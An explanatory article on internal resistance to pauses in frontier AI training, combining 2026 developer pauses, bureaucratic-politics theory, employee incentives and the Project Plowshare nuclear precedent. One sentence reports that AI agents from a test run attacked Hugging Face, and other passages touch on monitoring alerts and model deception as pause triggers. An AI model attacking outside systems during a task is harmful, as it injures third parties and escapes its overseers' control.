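# Resistance inside AI developers and governments to restrictions on frontier training

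## What a restriction on frontier training stops, and whom it affects

Frontier training produces AI models at least as capable as the best that exist at the time. A few companies do it, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, which both stopped or postponed parts of it in 2026 for safety reasons. A restriction is any rule or decision, made by a company or imposed by law, that stops, delays or caps frontier training. A pause is a restriction that temporarily stops some or all of the work.

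Researchers and engineers have to carry out the restrictions their leaders announce. Many work in technical units, meaning the teams, divisions or laboratories that mainly build or test the restricted technology. They may think the decision is mistaken, lose by it, or know of a technical reason why it will fail. On the bureaucratic politics view, an organisation's decisions result from bargaining among units with different interests and information, so announcing a pause opens a negotiation over exactly what will stop. Governments have had the same difficulty, notably with their nuclear weapons laboratories under the test bans. Some staff, however, press their leaders for a longer or stricter stop.

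### How developers make a frontier model

A model consists largely of weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in a neural network, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages that often overlap. After collecting and cleaning data, developers begin pretraining, exposing the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

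Post-training then refines the resulting base model. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises others. The reward can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as moderately demanding in computing power and highly demanding in labour. That rating uses evidence from before December 2025, and the largest RL runs may now need more computing power than it suggests. Developers seldom publish how many people work on each stage, so staffing is harder to compare than chips.

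Developers can evaluate a model, testing it for ability, faults and danger, throughout its development. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical account of a family of open-source language models, describes this approach, with findings from evaluation shaping later data and training. Each of its training stages starts from the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, that the previous stage produced. Stopping one stage therefore delays any work that needs its checkpoint, but teams can keep working from an older one. The K2-Horizon developers also introduced data for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps, before post-training began. Developers partly choose where one stage ends and the next begins, so their choice can affect what a rule that names a stage covers.

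A company may provide a trained model to its own staff, outside customers or both. Companies use models internally to help develop new ones. Axios reported, for example, that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. A rule that covers only public release does not restrict this internal use.

| Stage | Main needs | What can continue if only this stage stops |
|---|---|---|
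| Pretraining | Very large numbers of chips for weeks or months; data | Small experiments; post-training of existing base models |
| Reinforcement learning | Chips, skilled labour, secure training environments | Pretraining of the next base model; supervised fine-tuning |
| Evaluation | Chips to run the model; testers; secure test environments | Training, with less knowledge of what it is producing |
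| Internal use | Chips to run the model; access controls; monitoring | Training, with older models as research assistants |
| Release | Product staff; safeguards against misuse; chips to serve users | All training and all use inside the company |

Companies restricted several of these stages in 2026. Mathur (2026) reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had postponed a pretraining run and set a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve its successors. OpenAI said it had halted some RL in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and delayed a release in *Path to Astra* (2026).

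The final training run that produces a released model uses less of a developer's computing than the run's size suggests. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that such runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Three companies are a small sample, the error bars are wide, and the figures measure money rather than calculations performed, but a restriction that stops only the final run probably leaves most research computing unrestricted. The final run can also shrink while development grows. Epoch AI argued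 in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* that this had likely happened with GPT-5.

There is also no agreed formula for how useful a chip is at one stage compared with another. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) used a simplified mathematical model to look for the best way to divide computing power among pretraining, fine-tuning and RL. The answer depended on the total budget and the quality of supervision, and RL's best share did not consistently rise or fall as the budget grew. Results from such a simple model may not carry over to a real cluster, but they suggest why leaders would struggle to check a team's claim that stopping its stage will waste the others.

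### Voluntary, conditional and legal restrictions

A voluntary restriction is one that a developer adopts and can lift by itself. Staff who oppose it need to persuade only their own leaders, and they can keep trying for as long as it lasts. There is no settled vocabulary for these restrictions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but in the same essay he announces the postponement of his company's pretraining run. He is referring to AI development as a whole; delaying one frontier run for some weeks is still a pause, though a narrow one.

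In a conditional pause, a developer commits in advance to stop if a stated danger sign appears. Anthropic once promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI described a similar rule, on a much smaller scale, in August 2026. OpenAI's safety, security and research teams must pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority monitoring alert is a false positive. Such conditions shift the argument from whether stopping is wise to whether the sign has appeared, and the people best able to judge that often work in the unit that would have to stop.

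Legal restrictions bind a developer whether or not its leaders agree. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a restriction that would block training runs above a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. For example, they cite existing proposals for an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, with closer scrutiny of any run that crosses it. Their scheme has three parts: governance sets the rule, enforcement blocks or punishes violations, and verification checks afterwards whether developers complied. They argue that developers would ignore a rule without enforcement, that enforcement without verification would encourage secret evasion, and that inspectors could not identify a breach without a clear rule.

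Such a threshold also becomes outdated, because better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer calculations. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise it regularly. Many of the qualified experts would presumably have worked for the restricted developers, so the units would still have influence after the law passed.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the means for an internationally coordinated halt, but leave open which computing would need monitoring once it began. What a halt would achieve depends largely on the answer, because so much research computing lies outside the final training run. Amodei's proposals are milder, but Mathur reported that they would still let regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

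### Who loses and who gains when a run stops

Developers do not publish accounts of what each team gained or lost in a pause, so much of this section has to be inferred from the kind of work the teams do.

The pretraining team loses most directly when a large run stops. It has spent months preparing data and settings for one result, and its methods may become outdated during the delay if rivals keep training. It can also lose people. During its postponement, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams working on RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It then began to move more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur. Some of these employees may have welcomed the change.

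The effect on the RL team depends largely on which stage stops. If only pretraining halts, RL researchers keep an existing base model and may get the chips that pretraining no longer uses, though they will eventually need a new base model. If RL halts, so does their main work. Infrastructure engineers, who run the computing clusters, see expensive machines sit unused, but a pause may also bring them more work. After agents from a test run attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the isolation of its research environments, which it said took substantial engineering and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

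Product teams may notice little at first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued during the pause. A restriction hurts these teams later, when they have no new model to sell.

Safety and security teams are the most likely to benefit. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a shift of resources towards safety, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to its newly secured systems. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored, capacity that other teams might have wanted. But safety researchers need to study frontier models, so a broad stop on running those models can suspend their experiments too. A safety team may therefore support a pause in training but object to how the company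 carries it out.

Policy staff, who deal with governments and the public, gain evidence that the company accepts limits. They may also have to explain why a rival without such limits should not face a law. Leaders get credit for restraint but must also answer for any losses it causes. Anthropic waited 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) linked the shorter wait to investors' demand for rapid releases. Leaders also depend on the affected units to estimate what a pause will cost, which gives those units influence even when they have no vote.

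### Three forms of resistance

Open opposition means arguing directly that the restriction should end or never begin. For example, a developer might pause a pretraining run for three months because the finished weights would be too easy to steal. The head of pretraining might then write to the chief executive that a rival will take the lead, and ask her to cancel the pause.

An alternative-use proposal is a request to continue the restricted work, or something close to it, for another declared purpose. In the same imaginary company, the team suggests using the reserved chips to train a model of the planned size for medical research. The team is asking the chief executive to agree that her decision does not apply to this model, not to reverse it.

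Insistence on retained capabilities is a demand to keep the staff, equipment, research or readiness that would let work continue in part or restart quickly. Here the imaginary team accepts the three-month pause but wants to keep its members together, hold the cluster in reserve and carry out a short trial run every two weeks. Some of this is ordinary prudence, since a company that plans to resume in three months has reason to keep its specialists. The trial runs are harder to classify because they also involve a small amount of the forbidden work. If leaders write such a concession into the restriction, it becomes an exemption, a category of work that the restriction still permits.

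### Telling self-interest from a sound objection

All three forms of resistance can have good technical reasons behind them. The first test of a technical claim is whether it survives independent review. Suppose the pretraining team says that an interruption would destroy six weeks of progress. An engineer with no stake in the run could inspect the latest checkpoint and see how much work it preserves. Outside reviewers, however, may not have enough access to check such claims. UNN reported that Anthropic has agreed to independent evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have stopped short of giving outside evaluators as much access as an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property. If a reviewer could not see the relevant data, failure to confirm a claim is only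 weak evidence against it.

Another test is whether the unit would gain staff, chips, budget or standing from what it asks for. If so, that is a reason to want better evidence than the unit's word, though the claim may still be true. This applies equally to a security team that asks for a longer stop and a larger budget. Testimony against the speaker's own interest deserves more weight, as when a pretraining lead advises against starting her own run.

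Whether the work that continues would defeat the purpose of the restriction depends on what that purpose is. The imaginary medical model would defeat the purpose of preventing theft, because its weights would be about as valuable to a thief as those of the model it replaced. Small experiments would not, since they create nothing comparable to steal. If the company had instead stopped the run to slow the growth of capabilities, the same experiments would look much worse, because developers use them to learn what to build next. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its postponement, and Amodei acknowledged that this would recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Whether that research undercuts the delay depends on how much the delay was meant to improve security and how much it was meant to slow the pace.

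An objection that passes review and leaves the restriction's purpose intact should be accepted, even if the unit raising it stands to profit. But outsiders often cannot apply these tests, because companies and governments leave much of their internal bargaining unpublished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, especially models used only inside companies. In its August statement, OpenAI acknowledged that the new controls had drawbacks for research but did not say whether any team had argued against them. An absence of reports is therefore equally weak evidence that staff complied willingly or that they resisted in private.

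## Theory: why technical staff defend their programmes

Little of this bargaining is on record, so anyone trying to anticipate it has to rely on research into other organisations. Most of the theory comes from political scientists who studied governments, above all the American government during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union withdraw its nuclear missiles. A more recent argument is specific to AI companies and starts from their employees' pay and freedom to leave.

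### What happens to an order to stop

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) objected to explaining a government's actions as if one rational person had chosen them. He offered two alternatives. In the organisational-process model, a government is a loose alliance of large organisations, and its actions are mostly the output of their established routines. The governmental-politics model is a version of the bureaucratic politics view in which individual officials with unequal power bargain with each other. Allison compared interpreting a government's actions to watching a chess game on a screen. A spectator would naturally assume a single player, but might come to suspect that several organisations were moving their own pieces by fixed plans, or that a group of players was bargaining over each move.

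Hundreds of people can act together reliably only if they have rehearsed, so large organisations depend on standard procedures. Their leaders have to choose among the actions the organisation has prepared. By Allison's account, Tsar Nicholas II could mobilise the whole Russian army or none of it in 1914, because the army did not know how to carry out a partial mobilisation. Dependence on procedures also makes organisations slow to change. Allison's simplest rule is that an organisation's behaviour tomorrow will differ only slightly from its behaviour today. He adds that units resist tasks that conflict with their existing goals, and that they continue a programme after its costs exceed its benefits because they have staked too much on it. Larger changes usually follow a crisis that discredits the old procedures and brings in new people.

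If this is right, staff ordered to halt a training run will follow the nearest procedure they already have. That is probably the one for a technical interruption, in which they save a checkpoint, keep the cluster ready and prepare to resume. The developer would then keep its ability to continue the run, even if nobody intended to resist. Researchers moved to unfamiliar work would tend to make it resemble their old work. In March 1940, for example, General Marshall asked US Army intelligence to set up a branch for evaluating information. The staff grew, but at the end of 1941 the additions were still concentrated in the unit's existing work against subversion. A pretraining team assigned to safety might similarly propose to train a large model in order to study it. Allison expected the same difficulty in arms control. The Soviet air-defence organisation was building anti-missile systems largely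 by continuing what it already did, so he thought Soviet leaders would have to interfere with its work before any agreed limit could succeed.

Even close attention from the top may not ensure that an order is carried out. Kennedy ordered the Navy to draw the blockade line closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader more time to decide. According to public accounts, the Navy complied under protest. Allison worked backwards from the time and place of the first boarding and concluded that the destroyer involved had probably stayed on the Navy's original arc, 500 miles out. He inferred that Kennedy had to let one or more Soviet ships through instead. Allison admitted that this reconstruction was partly speculative, so it is better as an illustration than as proof.

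The governmental-politics model attributes the difficulty to people's interests and responsibilities. Its best-known proposition is "where you stand depends on where you sit". When the US services fought over money for the B-36 bomber, an admiral testified that the aircraft was a bad gamble with national security, while the Secretary of the Air Force claimed that it could destroy targets that armies would need years to reach. After a leader makes a decision, officials also bargain over how to carry it out. A leader who needs wide support often has to keep the decision and its reasons vague, so that people can agree to slightly different things for different reasons. Allison points out that this vagueness also makes it hard to show that anyone is stalling.

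A chief executive who wants the security, product and pretraining teams all to back a pause will be tempted to define "frontier training" loosely. The pretraining team can then argue that a slightly smaller run is allowed. Alternative-use proposals can attract a new ally with each declared purpose, since policy staff may like a medical model and product staff a cheaper one. The likely result is a compromise that nobody originally proposed, such as a shorter pause with several exemptions.

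### What a unit tries to protect

In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), Morton Halperin, a former US defence official who worked with Allison, gave a fuller account of units' interests. He argued that officials come to see the health of their own organisation as part of the national interest. They defend its budget, its morale and what he called its essence, which is the dominant group's view of what the organisation is for and which capabilities it should have. They also value autonomy, and Halperin thought that organisations would often accept less money if it came with more control.

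A unit's share of the budget can matter to its staff as much as the amount it receives. Kennedy's first defence budget raised Air Force spending by about 4%, yet the Air Force protested loudly. Allison attributes this to the fall in its share of the total. A training team might also protest against a pause that left its budget unchanged while the security team's doubled.

A pretraining team's essence is presumably large training runs. Halperin's account implies that the team would give up side projects fairly easily but would resist a transfer to well-funded monitoring work under another manager. It would prefer an alternative-use proposal that kept it training large models, even on a smaller budget. Leaders could learn something about the team's motives by offering it more money for different work. A team that mainly wanted resources should accept, while one defending its mission or independence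 should refuse. A refusal would not be conclusive, though, because the team might sincerely believe it would do the new work badly.

Safety teams have budgets and missions to defend too, and may want to keep controls in place after the danger has passed. They also resemble what Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, calls missionary institutions, which are agencies founded to embody an idea. He finds that insulating such an agency from other bureaucracies improves its chance of survival but reduces its wider influence. Similarly, a company that puts its safety reviewers in a separate unit may protect their independence but leave them with little say over the training teams' daily choices.

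### Leaders' dependence on the restricted unit

The unit that would have to stop training usually knows most about how dangerous the next model would be and how close rivals are, so leaders rely on it for more than an estimate of what a pause would cost. It has a reason to underestimate the danger and its lead over rivals, and to overestimate the cost of restarting, since each of these errors weakens the case for a pause. Allison warns leaders to expect incomplete and distorted information from each organisation about its part of a problem.

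Leaders can miss important information even when nobody lies to them. On 12 September 1962 an agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile. The report reached CIA headquarters on 21 September, two days after the heads of American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union would not place offensive missiles there. Such reports normally took nine to twelve days, and a faster route would have endangered the agents. Staff who choose what their superiors see may also not know which decision their superiors are about to make. At an AI developer, staff could similarly leave an unusual evaluation result for a routine weekly summary while leaders approved the next stage of training.

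Subordinates may also hold back what a leader does not want to hear. The CIA's director had told Kennedy in August that he suspected the Soviets of preparing to bring in offensive missiles, and had met a cool reception. His deputy was then reluctant to circulate the director's later telegrams outside the agency. This kind of distortion can also favour a pause. If a chief executive has publicly promised restraint, engineers may hesitate to tell her that its drawbacks are greater than she expected.

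In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, the political scientists Bendor and Hammond (1992) divide a subordinate's advantage into knowing that a problem exists, knowing what to do about it, and knowing how staff are carrying out the decision. They doubt that people with such an advantage would bargain openly, since a superior would realise something was wrong if she had to bargain with her own staff. Subtler methods should work better, such as offering a leader a single realistic option between two extremes, which they quote from Allison's later book. A training team might let its chief executive choose between cancelling the model, carrying on unchanged, and pausing for three months with regular trial runs. She would probably choose the pause, and might not ask for one without the trial runs.

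Leaders can reduce this dependence by paying close attention and drawing information from many parts of the organisation. Duplication also helps. Bendor and Hammond describe how the US Navy had several teams develop the same key component of its Polaris missile. If each of *n* independent teams has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula applies to reviews of a restart estimate. Suppose one reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting an inflated figure. With three independent reviewers, the chance that at least one would spot it is 87.5%. But if all three trained in the same team, or rely on data that the team selected, they are likely to miss the same errors, and the chance could be close to 50%.

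Estimates of rivals' progress are probably the hardest to check, because the evidence is inside other companies. Some of a leader's best sources will be employees who recently worked for a rival or are receiving offers from one, and these employees can also threaten to leave.

### Objections to the models

Stephen Krasner argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that theories of bureaucratic politics understate the power of the president. The president chooses most of the important officials, tends to choose people who share his values, and sets the rules under which they argue. He can compel the bureaucracy to present him with alternatives on the issues he spends time on, and officials know that crossing him is risky even on issues he isn't following. Krasner also worried that the theory let leaders blame their organisations for their own choices. A chief executive who says that her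 researchers would never accept a pause may be doing the same.

Bendor and Hammond ask why a president would bargain with people he has appointed and can dismiss. They find two reasons in the earlier literature: subordinates may have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, or may know things that the president does not. The bargaining account is much weaker when subordinates have neither advantage. The missile crisis itself fits the account poorly. The blockade seems to have been the option that Kennedy and his closest associates favoured, and the Secretary of Defense at first took a milder position than many of his uniformed subordinates, so his office did not predict his view.

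Conflicts over goals differ from conflicts over beliefs. People who want the same result can argue fiercely about how to achieve it, but they have reason to try persuading each other with evidence before they trade favours. Staff who disagree about whether a danger sign has appeared may therefore need a better test of the model rather than a compromise over the length of the pause. The two kinds of conflict are hard to separate in practice, because people may sincerely believe whatever suits their team.

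Other objections concern the models' logic. Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison's assumptions are unclear, and that his two alternatives overlap because both appear to involve many people with limited foresight and different goals. This can make it hard to tell evidence for one from evidence for the other. For example, a paused team might keep its cluster ready out of habit or as part of a bargain. Bendor and Hammond also argue that the governmental-politics model includes so many influences, down to individual personality, that almost no outcome could count against it. *Allison’s Slow “Waltz” with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*, published by E-International Relations, objects that Allison denied that states are rational actors but then assumed much the same of the senior officials whom he and Halperin treated as the main players.

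Organisations may also be less rigid than the organisational-process model suggests. Bendor and Hammond use chess to show that simple routines can produce complex behaviour, since its six kinds of piece each follow simple rules, yet nobody can exhaust the possible games. They also argue that routines make difficult collective work possible, and that organisations which employ people from different professions can adapt in ways no single profession would. A developer may therefore pause more competently than Allison's account implies. But its staff could also combine permitted routines, such as small experiments, further training of an old checkpoint and repeated evaluation, into something close to the work the pause was supposed to stop.

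Some of these objections have answers. Allison offered his propositions as tendencies that hold "more or less" in a given case, and warned that there were few studies of particular organisations. Krasner's point also depends on the leader's attention. In a test by Wilfrid Kohl that Bendor and Hammond cite, bureaucratic politics flourished mostly when the president and his aides gave an issue little attention or had no clear preference. A chief executive may give a pause her full attention in the week she announces it and much less two months later, when engineers are asking which experiments it covers. Resistance through implementation should therefore grow over time and be greatest where the original order was vague.

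*Crisis Management and Decision-Making*, Defense.info's review of the book that grew out of Allison's work, reports that he and his later co-author, Philip Zelikow, think their analysis also fits decisions below the level of national strategy, particularly in organisations that face unpredictable conditions and crises. AI developers meet that description, so the analysis may apply to them too. However, a chief executive can usually dismiss an engineer more easily than a president can dismiss a civil servant, and the engineer may have a better job offer.

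### Employees who can leave for a rival

The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* focuses on this freedom to leave. AGI labs are companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The post appeared after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and its author suggests that a sudden pause could provoke a staff backlash similar in scale to the one his dismissal caused. The author admits to knowing "approximately nothing about internal governance at AGI labs", so the post is an argument from incentives rather than inside knowledge.

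The post argues that a conditional pause would force many senior staff who train frontier models to change roles, leave some with little to do, and perhaps put some out of work. These employees often have higher status and longer records than colleagues in safety or product teams, so they are well placed to mobilise the rest of the workforce. They also have inside knowledge and rare skills that would help any rival that hired them. A company that expects to lose many of them therefore has a strong reason never to pause, and one that pauses anyway will tend to lose employees to companies that did not. The post adds that these departures would increase the risk to everyone else, because the staff would help more companies reach the dangerous level of capability that triggered the pause, and any one of those companies might fail to stop.

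In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members can respond when they are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more inclined to speak up. A believable threat of exit strengthens voice, because leaders have more reason to listen to someone they might lose. But when leaving is very easy, people may not bother to argue first, and the most capable may go earliest, which leaves the organisation with weaker critics.

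In these terms, the post describes how exit can give one group's voice unusual force. The frontier researchers may never have to resign or threaten to, if leaders anticipate their reaction and drop the idea of a pause. Outsiders would see almost nothing of this influence, and leaders would find it hard to interpret because they would be responding to departures they only imagine. Hirschman's scheme also applies to a group the post leaves out, staff who joined because the company promised caution and who may leave if it refuses to pause. Leaders therefore need to compare the departures a pause would cause with those it would prevent.

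The effect on rivals makes this a problem of strategy as well as management. Bendor and Hammond criticise Allison for treating rational choice as one actor's decision when the result depends on what the other side does, and they illustrate the difference with the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers might face the same dilemma if each ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as continuing while the other pauses, both pausing, both continuing, and pausing alone. Each then does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue even though both would prefer a joint pause. Departing staff make this worse by raising the reward for continuing while a rival is paused and increasing the loss from pausing alone. But leaders may not rank the outcomes this way. Those who thought the next model was likely to cause a disaster might prefer a joint pause even to taking the lead, which would make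 agreement easier.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher earns $500,000 a year and is due stock worth $4 million over the next four years. If she stays and nothing changes, she gets $2 million in salary and $4 million in stock, or $6 million in all. A rival offers the same salary and $4.4 million in stock, or $6.4 million in all. But she likes her colleagues and believes in her employer, and would want $800,000 to give that up. The offer is therefore worth $5.6 million to her, so she stays.

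Suppose a six-week pause lowers the value of her company's stock by 5% and a one-year pause lowers it by 40%, while her salary continues in both cases. Suppose also that the other frontier researchers have the same pay and the same offer, but differ in how much extra pay they would need to leave their present job. These amounts are spread evenly between $400,000 and $2.4 million. Researchers will leave if the rival's package exceeds their present one by more than the amount they need.

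| Situation | Her package if she stays | Value to her of the rival's offer | Share of frontier researchers who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | $6.0 million | $5.6 million | 0% |
| Six-week pause | $5.8 million | $5.6 million | 10% |
| One-year pause | $4.4 million | $5.6 million | 80% |
| One-year pause, half the stock replaced by cash | $5.2 million | $5.6 million | 40% |
| One-year pause, rival pauses too and its stock also falls 40% | $4.4 million | $3.84 million | 0% |

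She stays through the six-week pause but leaves during the one-year pause. She would leave if the stock price fell by more than 10%, because a 10% fall would wipe out the $400,000 advantage of staying. She would react to the fall she expects, so a six-week pause that looked likely to last a year could have nearly the same effect as a year-long one.

To see when departures cost the company its lead, let *L* be the lead in months, *P* the length of the pause in months, and *d* the share of frontier researchers who join the rival. Assume that hiring the whole team would double the rival's speed during the pause, and that losing the whole team would set the company back by 12 months. Smaller losses have proportionate effects. The lead that remains is

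*L* − *P*(1 + *d*) − 12*d*.

With a six-month lead and a six-week pause, counted as 1.5 months, the remaining lead is 4.5 − 13.5*d* months, where *d* is the share of the team that leaves. The lead disappears when one-third of the team leaves. At the 10% in the table, the company would still lead by a little over three months.

A one-year pause uses up a six-month lead even if nobody leaves. A company would need a much longer lead for departures to decide the result. With a 15-month lead, the formula gives 3 − 24*d*, so the company can lose only 12.5% of the team, far less than the 80% in the table. To keep departures to 12.5%, it would have to replace all but $625,000 of each researcher's stock with cash. For a team of 200, that would cost $675 million over four years.

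The model assumes that losing the whole team would set the company back 12 months, a figure that only the team itself can estimate well. If the team's managers doubled it to 24, the share of the team whose departure would eliminate a six-month lead during a six-week pause would fall from 33% to about 18%. The chief executive might then abandon a pause that she could safely have ordered. The model is also too simple, because it treats all researchers as equally valuable, takes no account of those who would leave if the company did not pause, and assumes that the rival has room for everyone.

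### Remedies and doubts about them

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* recommends that companies warn employees early, perhaps through an internal prediction market in which staff bet on the chance of a pause. It also recommends keeping a reorganisation plan up to date and offering unhappy staff paid leave, possibly for several years. Its other suggestions are a culture that honours personal sacrifice for safety and agreements between several companies to pause together. One commenter adds that companies should pay people mainly in money that keeps its value when frontier work stops, and another proposes buying back the shares employees already hold. In the worked example, cash and a joint pause have the largest effects because they directly change the comparison with the rival's offer.

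Advance notice would not reduce a researcher's losses from a pause, but people who expected one would be less likely to feel that the company had broken a promise. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* proposes telling every new employee that the company plans to pause at some point and that their stock may then lose much of its value. Candidates who could not accept this might go elsewhere, which would make a later pause easier but might leave the company with a weaker team and a smaller lead. The same post suggests that a paused company could continue to work on narrower systems, such as protein-folding or self-driving models. This alternative-use proposal would give researchers something worthwhile to do, but leaders would have to check that the narrower work did not drift back towards the restricted kind.

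A commenter on the employee-incentives post also suggests a "pause role", a project or team that each employee would expect to join if frontier work stopped. Allison's organisational-process model supports this idea if people practise the role rather than just see it on a chart. However, the commenter concedes that detailed plans are difficult because the useful work depends on what caused the pause. A theft of model weights would call for security engineers, while signs of deception in a model would call for researchers who could study it.

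One commenter objects that the post exaggerates the disruption, since software firms often reorganise and sometimes move large parts of the company between very different teams at once. The people who run servers or clean data need not care much what the work is for, so the main change would affect a fairly small number of researchers, who probably have safety projects in mind already. This is plausible for support staff but weaker for the researchers, because the post's argument depends on a few people with unusual knowledge and good offers elsewhere. The commenter admits that moving a firm's biggest teams would be unusual. Another participant could think of few large companies that had switched their work within days or weeks, apart from those forced to at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the alternative was to lose much of their profit.

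Some commenters would prefer to increase safety work as the danger grows rather than switch to it suddenly. A company that already devoted a large share of its people and computing to safety could move the rest gradually, whereas one with a tiny safety team would struggle and probably would not pause at all. Another commenter, apparently an Anthropic employee, notes that the company had promised to plan for a pause and expects the danger behind it to be more stressful than the pause itself. If so, a frightening enough discovery might hold staff together, but a precautionary pause with no visible incident would be harder to sustain.

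A more sceptical commenter doubts that keeping the staff would help for long. The commenter argues that frontier researchers are scarce because only a few thousand people have had access to large computing clusters, and that rivals could train tens of thousands more while the paused company spent billions on people it had told not to advance the technology. AI systems might also take over enough of the research that rivals no longer needed to hire those people. The example above assumes a one-year setback if the whole team left, but the setback would be shorter if models did more of the work. Researchers would then also have less bargaining power, since leaders would have less reason to fear losing them.

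Governments could also prevent departures by law. One commenter expects them to nationalise the companies once AI becomes militarily decisive, and to forbid researchers from emigrating or working for anyone else. Researchers could then oppose a restriction only through voice. But the commenter does not expect nationalisation to produce a pause, because a government that took over the companies for military reasons would probably want faster development.

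## Historical case: peaceful nuclear explosions as an alternative use

When governments first negotiated a ban on nuclear testing, American weapons designers had a proposal ready for an alternative use of nuclear explosions. Project Plowshare was a US programme to use them for civil engineering, such as digging harbours and canals or releasing natural gas from rock. Its supporters asked President Eisenhower to let these explosions continue while weapons tests stopped. The programme lasted about 18 years, long enough to compare its results with what its supporters had promised.

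### Origins at Livermore

In the summer of 1956, Harold Brown, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, proposed a symposium on non-military uses of nuclear explosions, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) traces his interest to that year's Suez crisis, which made him wonder whether nuclear explosives could dig a new sea-level canal. Livermore held the symposium in February 1957. In June the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran both military and civilian nuclear work, set up the Plowshare programme inside its Division of Military Application. The AEC kept the whole programme secret at first because civil and military devices had very similar designs, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*. That September, the first fully contained American underground test gave the laboratory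 useful data and a reason to ask for more money.

Plowshare developed alongside the test-ban negotiations. In June 1957, the United States was pressing for a temporary suspension of hydrogen-bomb tests at disarmament talks in London. On June 24, three University of California physicists, including Livermore's Edward Teller, argued to Eisenhower for a "clean" bomb that would produce little fallout. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles then wrote to the president urging him not to reverse his position on a ban, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*.

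The AEC announced Plowshare in June 1958. On 7 October, Teller, by then Livermore's director, sent the AEC a two-year plan that included two Alaskan harbours, a canal across the Alaskan peninsula, oil extraction from tar sands and a test of a new explosive design. On 31 October the United States and the Soviet Union began a moratorium on nuclear testing.

### Why a civil explosion is also a weapons experiment

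At a meeting with Dulles in August 1958, General Alfred Starbird, director of the AEC's military division, explained that peaceful explosions needed small, clean devices, which used the same sensitive designs as the best weapons. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, AEC chairman John McCone told the same meeting that America's clean bombs were too large for use in the field. A small, clean device developed to make canal digging safer would therefore also have helped fill this military gap.

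Starbird also said that the United States would reveal advanced designs if it let foreign inspectors examine its peaceful devices. Using old designs would leave it with less to hide but would slow Plowshare's progress. He thought that without very close international supervision, a country could use peaceful explosions to conceal weapons tests. Observers can measure the size of an explosion from the ground motion and can inspect the crater, but they can't determine from either what the designers learned about the device. The imaginary medical AI model discussed earlier raises a similar problem, because its developers would learn how to train a large model whatever they later used it for.

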